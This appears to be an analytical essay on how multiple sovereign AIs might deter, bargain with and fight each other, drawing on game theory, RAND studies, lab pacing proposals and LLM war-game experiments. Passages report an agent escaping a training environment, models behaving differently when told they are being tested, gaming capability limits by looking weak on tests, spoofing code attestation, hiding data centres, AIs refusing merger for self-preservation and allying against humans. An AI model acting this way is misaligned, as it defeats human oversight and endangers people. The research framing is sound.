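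Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. When states have carried out sabotage, the effects have often been temporary. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme.

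One weakness of the scheme is that it is hard to decide what should trigger sabotage. Mutual assured destruction deters states from launching a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas sabotage has to deter them from building something, and a bid for world domination may look like ordinary training until late. If AI were improving fast, spies who took two months to recognise such a bid might be far too late. Bombs might also destroy the chips but miss a copy of the weights. And a country with nuclear weapons might not believe a threat to bomb its data centres, because it could retaliate.

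A defender of the scheme could reply that sabotage only has to cause delay. If the rivals are three months behind, a three-month interruption lets them catch up. Sabotage also needn't be certain to succeed, because even a moderate chance of losing a very expensive project could deter a government. These replies are fairly good for a slow race with two or three large projects that everyone can see, but weaker for a fast one.

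In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) takes a bleaker view of sabotage. He models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gets 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage then earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. So both sabotage, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if neither had.

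In Root's model, both sides carry out sabotage, so the threat doesn't keep the peace. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Players who will meet again often have a reason to cooperate, but that reason is weak if a breakthrough might end the contest. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI. The model has only two players, and its results depend on the payoffs Root chose.

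With 24 sovereign AIs, any of 23 rivals might stop a bid for dominance. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing and acting, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 91 percent

That would be a strong deterrent, but each AI might leave the job to another. If they had similar training, they might also all miss the same signs. More watchers would also mean more false alarms. Each of the 24 would watch 23 others. If each mistook a given rival's ordinary work for a bid for dominance once a century, there would be five or six false alarms a year.

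Sabotage would also be harder to limit between sovereign AIs than between states. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges but didn't threaten its leaders' lives. An AI's data centres would contain both the AI and the next model it was training, so the AI might not be able to tell whether an attack was meant to delay that model or to kill the AI itself.

### Riding out an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), another RAND paper, is more concerned with surviving the race to AGI than with stopping or winning it. States race because they expect whoever gets AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and Frelinger and Mueller regard an all-out race as a serious danger in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons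 as those weapons change, because a rival has less reason to strike first if it can't win that way.

They are inspired by what made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable, such as missile submarines. When most nuclear weapons were on bombers at known airfields, each side had reason to fear that a surprise attack would disarm it. Once both had submarines that could survive an attack and fire back, neither had to strike first.

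A government can pursue resilience alone, without knowing how close its rivals are to AGI. But resilience would tend to weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. It could also alarm rivals, who might not be able to tell whether a state moving its data centres under mountains was protecting itself or preparing to dominate everyone else. And in a fast intelligence explosion, the defences might be out of date before they were finished.

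Sovereign AIs might be better than states at surviving attacks, since they could keep backups in many places. Surprise attacks would then be less tempting, but it would also be harder for the others to stop an AI that was becoming more powerful than the rest.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the speed limit

In late 2026 two AI companies began to discuss something like arms control. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. That month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, much like a state that disarms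 alone.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed defining a shared limit as a score that developers would agree not to pass until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

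The score measures how well a model predicts text in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of writing. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, *L*, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he didn't know what they would be.

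Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.71. If the rules barred losses below 0.70 per token, the second model would be almost at the limit, while the first could still improve substantially. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its source code to a competitor.

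Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

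OpenAI's own figures support this criticism. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He still considers the measure useful, partly because the figures show pretraining improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also thought a company could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model. A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weak on tests, when they usually want them to look strong. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed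 to some recent incidents.

Nuclear arms control ran into a similar problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could count. They then put several warheads on each missile, adding thousands over the following years.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Another approach is to limit the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that such a limit must slow progress even if companies relabel their work to get around it, and that experts must be able to agree on which work counts. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

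Limiting only the computing power used to train each model would probably fail. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

Somebody would have to check whatever the companies measured, and a company that opens its records to an inspector may help its competitors. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's best estimate that AI research at Anthropic had doubled in pace, with a possible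 range from a 30 percent increase to a tripling. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

The exchange offers some evidence for both the realists and Keohane. Two competitors published figures that they would normally keep secret, apparently because they thought a shared standard was worth the disclosure. But by 4 December they had not agreed on a measure, and OpenAI's proposal didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The companies can also ask a government to impose the limit on all of them, which sovereign AIs could not do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) had already proposed principles for such a law in November.

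## How would sovereign AIs bargain, and when would they fight?

Sovereign AIs would have no court above them, so they would have to settle their disputes by agreement or by force. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and powers able to plan a war should foresee this, which gives them a reason to agree instead. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight even when they understand the losses war brings. His reasoning applies to any rational powers, so it is a good place to start with AIs.

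### Fearon's puzzle

Suppose two powers, A and B, both want a region of chip factories worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, the winner takes the whole region, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. On average, war is worth this much to each:

A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A would prefer any share above 50 to war, and B would prefer any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon called this the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so more destructive weapons make it wider.

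The model reveals a gap in the realist explanation of war. Realists are right that nothing under anarchy stops one power from attacking another, but that doesn't explain why either would choose war over a deal that would spare both sides its losses. Fearon found three possible reasons. The two sides may have private information and a motive to lie about it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing in the example.

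| Situation | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | A's share under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A has a 60 percent chance | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| A expects to win with 80 percent probability, B with 60 | 70 | 50 | No deal possible |
| Attacking first adds 5 points to either side's chance | 55 | 35 | 55 to 65 |
| Attacking first adds 15 points | 65 | 45 | No deal possible |
| Half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole | 71 | 55 | No deal possible |

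### Secrets and indivisible prizes

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain a war, because the two sides could correct it by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons not to do so honestly. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe their boasts about their forces, and revealing how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

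Sovereign AIs would have this problem severely, since a rival could repair any software flaw they revealed to it. But they might have a remedy that Japan lacked. Two of them could write a small program together, give it their war plans, and have it output only each side's odds of winning before deleting everything. A group at Princeton has tested a similar method for nuclear warheads, which checks that two objects match without recording how either is built. However, the program could evaluate only what the AIs gave it, and a plan might leave out a secret weapon or include a thousand drones that didn't exist.

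AIs with similar training might also make similar forecasts, which would help them avoid war even if the forecasts were wrong. If A and B both believed that A had an 80 percent chance of winning when the true chance was 60 percent, they would still find a split that both preferred to war, because only disagreement about the odds could rule out every such split.

Fearon considered indivisible prizes the least convincing of his three causes of war. Powers can add money or other concessions to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. When states treat a prize as indivisible, domestic politics is often the reason. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and probably no one considered having two candidates take turns. A sovereign AI that didn't have to worry about public opinion could agree to an unusual arrangement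 like that.

An AI's goals might bring the problem back, though. Fearon assumed leaders don't enjoy gambling everything on a war, and named Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might want something that only near-total control could give it, such as a guarantee that nobody would ever build a certain machine. In the table's last row, a share of *x* is worth *x*²/100 to each side, so A holds out for about 71 and B for about 55, and no split satisfies both. They could still draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for A, which would give them the same odds as a war without the damage. But the loser would have to give up the whole region without a fight, and the winner would need some reason to expect the loser to do so.

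### When nobody can rely on a promise

The commitment problem is the most serious of the three for AIs, because it can cause war even between powers that know everything about each other. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 percent before the two can settle anything. A could then get 80 by fighting, so B can expect at most 20 from a later deal. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks.

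A would promise B 35 to prevent this, since it would keep 65 instead of the 50 it expects from an immediate war. But once A is stronger, nothing would force it to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, not necessarily a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger.

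Fast growth would make this far more common. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, A's chance rises from 60 to 90 percent when its resources have doubled about 2.6 times relative to B's. That takes about 31 months if each doubling takes a year, but about five months if each takes two months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online forum essay, applies Fearon's causes of war to the race for advanced AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems.

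A could try to buy B off immediately. In Fearon's fuller model, the prize yields something every year and the rising power makes all the demands. With the same odds, and war costs again a tenth of the prize's total value, the most A can offer is everything the prize yields this year. B gets nothing afterwards, so it accepts only if this year's yield is at least 30 percent of the prize's total value to it. A government facing an election might accept such a bargain, but an AI that planned for centuries would not. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it would make the AI more likely to fight.

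Giving away strength works better than giving away income. In the eighteenth century, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the balance between them hardly changed. If A gave B enough chips to keep A's later chance of winning at 80 percent, B could hope for as much as 30 in a later deal and would have less reason to attack. Chips are easier to hand over than provinces full of people. If A's growth came from better software, A would have to share that too.

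An advantage to attacking first can also make a deal impossible. Fearon compares the powers to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't deter an ambush that eliminates the other side. In the example, peace becomes impossible once striking first rather than second changes A's chance of winning by more than 20 points, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. Fearon found no leaders who reasoned this way, even in July 1914, when many believed attackers had a large advantage. He thought such advantages usually narrow the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it, so war still needs some other cause. The advantage might be larger between AIs if a single computer attack could disable a rival before it responded.

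### Showing a rival the code

An AI might be able to prove its intentions, which states can't do, because those intentions are in some sense written in a file. If A could use its code to show B that it would keep a promise however strong it became, there would be no reason for the preventive war in the example.

B would first have to understand the code, which is hard because no one can read a promise in trillions of numbers the way a lawyer reads a treaty clause. B could test A's behaviour instead, but an AI may behave differently during a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war under 32 combinations of circumstances. He repeated each question ten times, with and without an added sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. The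 sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed what the models' answers depended on. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models. Adding it made civilian deaths the strongest influence for 12, largely because the models gave less weight to success. Chupilkin points out that this doesn't show deception, and a model told about human values might reasonably take the sentence as an instruction. For a rival power, the reason would matter less than the fact that the AI behaved somewhat differently during testing than it would afterward.

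A may find it even harder to prove that it is running the code it showed B. B could compare a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, with the fingerprint A's computers report for the code they are running. But A controls those computers and could make them report the right fingerprint while running something else. Some chips address this by signing a statement about their software with a secret key that even their owner can't read. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors, which would have let them forge the statements.

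The tools used to build software can be rigged too. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, that secretly added a back door to other programs. It also copied the code that did this into every new version of itself, so the source code showed nothing suspicious. Two AIs could avoid this by making chips and compilers together from scratch, at great expense. Even then, A could let B inspect 39 data centres and secretly run a different AI in a fortieth. B would have to search for it, perhaps by tracking electricity use and chip deliveries, much as inspectors search for hidden nuclear plants.

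### Programs that read each other

If AIs solved these problems, they could make a kind of agreement that states can't. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described the principle in 2004 and called it program equilibrium, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces its simplest example to a 1984 paper. The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Root used to model sabotage. In this version, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

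The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects, meaning it takes the harmful action. If both players submit it, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to a nastier program, because the other player's program would detect the difference and defect. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) reports the general result that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the example, that would include every split from 50 to 70. The method can enforce a split but doesn't help the two sides choose one.

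Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs would defect if one were written in C++ and the other in Python, even if they did the same thing. A more robust program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two of these meet, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that both will find their proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The 2016 paper extends this to programs with limited time to search.

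Another approach replaces the proof with a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. The other program may in turn simulate the first, but at 5 percent the chain ends after 20 steps on average. With a third player, the simulations multiply, because each one starts almost two more on average. Among 24 sovereign AIs, each would start almost 22, and the fifth level would have about five million simulations. A stream of random numbers shared by all the players could stop every simulation at the same step, but then all 24 would have to trust whoever supplied it.

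Time limits could cause other accidents. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a rule under which a program that never finishes counts as defecting. If a rule like that were applied with a time limit, an AI that thought for too long would look hostile.

All these programs are tiny compared with a real AI, about which nobody could prove much. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models read an opponent's code and predict what it will do. This is more practical, but it replaces a proof with a prediction, and an AI that knew how its rival made predictions could write code to mislead it. Program equilibrium might work best for narrow tasks. For example, two AIs could give control of a disputed power station to a pair of short, readable programs and keep the rest of their code private.

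### A successor built together

Wei Dai, who argued that AI would favour very large organisations, has also suggested that AIs could cooperate by merging. Two AIs would design a successor that combined their goals, watch each other build it, and give it everything they owned. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do roughly this. Merging would avoid the preventive war in the example, because A's future strength would belong to a successor that also pursued B's goals. The successor's code would also be easier to verify, since both sides would have seen every chip and file go in.

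The usual way to combine two sets of goals is a weighted sum:

*w* × (value to A) + (1 − *w*) × (value to B)

Giving A's goals a weight of 0.6, to match its 60 percent chance of winning a war, can produce a very unequal split. If each side values the prize in proportion to its share, each unit moved from B to A adds 0.6 to the successor's weighted total and subtracts only 0.4, so the successor gives A everything. If the value of a share rises with its logarithm, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the successor divides the prize 60 to 40. The two AIs would therefore need to know each other's goals in detail, and each could gain by misrepresenting its own. They could avoid this by writing the split itself into the successor's goals, but then they would have to foresee everything to be split.

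Disagreement about facts causes further trouble. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that when partners have different beliefs, the most efficient compromise gives more weight over time to the goals of whichever partner predicts events better, so they are in effect betting their influence on their forecasts. An AI might accept a bet that it would later regret, but it could not object because it would no longer exist by then.

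Merging also requires both AIs to give up everything, and neither could be sure that the other had. If A kept a secret data centre, it could wait until B had shut down and then attack the successor, or try to win it over through a back door hidden in its training. Transferring one percent at a time would limit what a cheat could gain at each step, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared reserve. Some AIs would refuse to merge on any terms if they valued their own survival for its own sake.

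### The rush to commit first

AIs that can make binding promises could also make binding threats. Suppose A can prove that it will fight unless it gets 69. B's best reply is to accept 31, which is slightly better than war. But B could instead commit first to demanding 49, which would leave A with 51. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 118, and they fight over a prize they could have shared.

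Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so an AI might commit before thinking carefully about what to demand. It might even avoid learning about its rival, because knowing that the rival had already committed would give it a reason to give in.

A commitment is useless if the other side doesn't hear of it in time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders, but kept it secret from the Americans, so it could not deter them. AIs could easily repeat this mistake because they act so quickly. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross half the world by cable, and in that time two AIs could both bind themselves before either heard of the other's commitment.

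B could protect itself with a policy of sometimes refusing. Suppose both sides consider 60 a fair share for A. If B rejects a demand for 69 at least 47.4 percent of the time, A's average result is no better than if it had asked for 60:

0.526 × 69 + 0.474 × 50 ≈ 60

A then has no reason to be greedy, and B doesn't have to threaten certain war. This depends on the two having similar ideas of fairness. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 65 and B thinks 55, both may behave reasonably by their own standards and still sometimes fight.

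Both the danger and the hopes for peace depend on technology that lets an AI prove what it will do. An AI that couldn't prove it would keep a treaty couldn't prove it would carry out a threat either, so its rivals could treat an extreme demand as a bluff.

### Language models in war games

Nobody can observe sovereign AIs bargaining, but researchers have had language models play the leaders of states. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran early games of this kind with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, the same model played all eight imaginary nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, on rare occasions, used nuclear weapons.

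These models are long out of date, and a small change to their instructions could change the result. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. That is reassuring about a military adviser whose owner writes its instructions, but a sovereign AI would have no owner to write them.

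In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in much richer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player nuclear crises over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Two other games reached that level because the simulation randomly changed GPT-5.2's choice to a more severe one.

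Private information and bluffing mattered in much the way Fearon's theory suggests. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes by attacking opponents who had learned to expect restraint. Threats mostly failed, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

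No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. But the rules encouraged this. On each turn, territory went to whichever side escalated more, a large enough lead won the game, and no game could end in an agreed settlement. A player that conceded would lose ground and get nothing in return, so the game largely removed the bargaining range that makes war a puzzle. The scenario also supplied some of the models' reasoning. In every game between a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before an opportunity closed, but the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its chance might not come again.

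When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that AIs with the same training would naturally get along.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a far simpler game that is close to Fearon's gunslingers. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games, 80 of each kind.

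| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The difference between two-player and three-player war rates is partly due to having one more player that might attack. If all players were equally likely to attack, independently of each other, a war rate of 65 percent with two players would become 79 percent with three. The extra player also seems to have changed behaviour, since Anthropic's Sonnet never fought in the basic two-player game, but 30 percent of its three-player games ended in war.

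Messages helped even though players did not have to keep their word. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack a period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. The proposal could not be enforced, whereas program equilibrium would make such a rule binding. The universal war in games of known length fits a standard argument from game theory. Attacking is safe in the last period because no one can punish it later, so there is no point in cooperating in the period before, and so on back to the beginning. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. The models were trained on a great deal of game theory, and some produced this argument before attacking.

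None of these players had data centres to protect, goals that outlasted the game, or any means of reading each other's code or making binding commitments. Models' choices were also unstable in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models 151 scenarios in thousands of versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases.

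Even the language of a prompt can affect what a model decides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision to make for a country with a nuclear monopoly and varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. A rival that inspected such a model in one language would learn little about what it would do in the other.

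## How would human beings fare among sovereign AIs?

Sovereign AIs could kill human bystanders in a war with each other, or agree to a peace that excludes people. Several writers still think people would be safer among many sovereign AIs than under one.

If a single AI is in charge, what happens to people depends almost entirely on whether its goals are aligned with theirs. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that humanity's ruler is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people are more likely to survive with the large population.

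They add that people might have some influence even if most AIs were misaligned, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two hostile blocs of AIs each have 49 percent of the world's strength and people have 2 percent. Whichever bloc people join would have the majority. A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the same possibility with two superintelligent AIs, neither of which people could defeat alone. But people have this influence only when the blocs are nearly tied. If the blocs had 55 and 43 percent, the larger would have the majority whichever side people joined. In either case, the blocs could also make peace and divide the people's 2 percent between them.

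Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, compares rule by one AI with rule by many in good, bad and middling cases. In the worst case, AIs use people as slaves, later ignore them, and eliminate any who get in the way. Wu thinks extinction would be less likely with several AIs, because one might protect people if human extinction would help its rivals more than itself. In the best case, every AI wants to help, but one might misunderstand what people want and, say, keep them happy with drugs. Other AIs could stop it, whereas nobody could correct a sole ruler. In the middling cases, people could side with the AIs that favoured them.

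Wu also cites a Chinese proverb about a fisherman who profits when a snipe and a clam fight. But bystanders often fare worse, as Belgium did in 1914, when Germany invaded it to get at France even though it was neutral. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people might become "civilian casualties" of a long conflict between AIs, and their preference for many powers depends on such conflicts being rare. AIs might also have less reason than human enemies to avoid biological weapons, which would not infect them.

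*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of a single power. It could impose its values permanently, the competition to lead it would favour ruthless people, and one accident or deception could ruin everything. History offers some support. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could resume them, but Columbus could ask Spain after Portugal's king turned him down. His voyages did not help the people he met in the Caribbean.

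### How many friendly AIs would be enough?

If 24 AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is:

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92 percent

If all 24 AIs succeed or fail together, the chance that any are aligned stays at 10 percent. The average number of aligned AIs is 2.4 whether or not their outcomes are independent. With independent outcomes, people would have one, two or three aligned AIs in most possible futures, while with a shared outcome they would have all 24 in one future out of ten and none in the rest.

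| Aligned AIs that people need | Chance if the 24 are independent | Chance if they share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 10% |
| 3 | 44% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 10% |
| 12 | Less than one in a million | 10% |

Independence is much better for people if one friendly AI is enough to protect them, slightly worse if it takes five friendly AIs, and hopeless if half of all the AIs must be friendly.

AIs with similar training would probably often succeed or fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper suggests that the causes include the internet text that the models share, similar training on human feedback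 and similar designs. Voting among models doesn't remove shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five models writing software improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

A simple formula covers the cases between independence and a shared fate. Let *r* be the chance that one common cause decides the matter for all 24 AIs, which in this model is also the correlation between any two of them. The chance that at least one is aligned is then:

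0.10*r* + 0.92(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the chance is 51 percent. If *r* is as high as the correlation between the forecasting errors, the chance falls to between 25 and 31 percent. Nobody has measured *r* for alignment, so these figures only show how quickly the advantage of having many AIs could disappear.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that measures of how similar models are depend on the baseline used. Two models may fail the same questions because the questions are hard, just as two students may both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying. This matters when judging whether the models influenced each other, but it offers little comfort to people living among sovereign AIs, because if alignment is a hard problem, two dozen developers could all fail at it separately.

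They could also fail because they rely on the same methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. One such condition is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, and a race could make this true of all developers at once.

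Sovereign AIs would be least independent of one another if several governments ran stolen copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

One aligned AI might not be able to protect anyone, because defence can require much more control than attack. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI guarding a house. A rival might cut off the power or burn out the AI's chips with a laser, so the AI would have to watch and control an enormous area around the house. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a similar problem in software. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, they have only a 1 percent chance of finding the same one. The defender becomes safe only after finding nearly all of the flaws,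 which takes much more effort than finding one.

A friendly AI would therefore also have to be strong. In the earlier illustration, only four of the 24 powers are great powers. Even if each power's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', the probability that at least one of those four is aligned is about 34 percent.

### Could the AIs unite against people?

Andrew Critch's work on programs that read each other's code offers hope for peace between AIs, but people couldn't take part in such agreements. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that AIs with conflicting goals might unite against people even without reading each other's code. He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe trying to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they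 meet far more often and understand each other far better. They soon discover the scheme and find they can offer each other more than the tribe can offer either.

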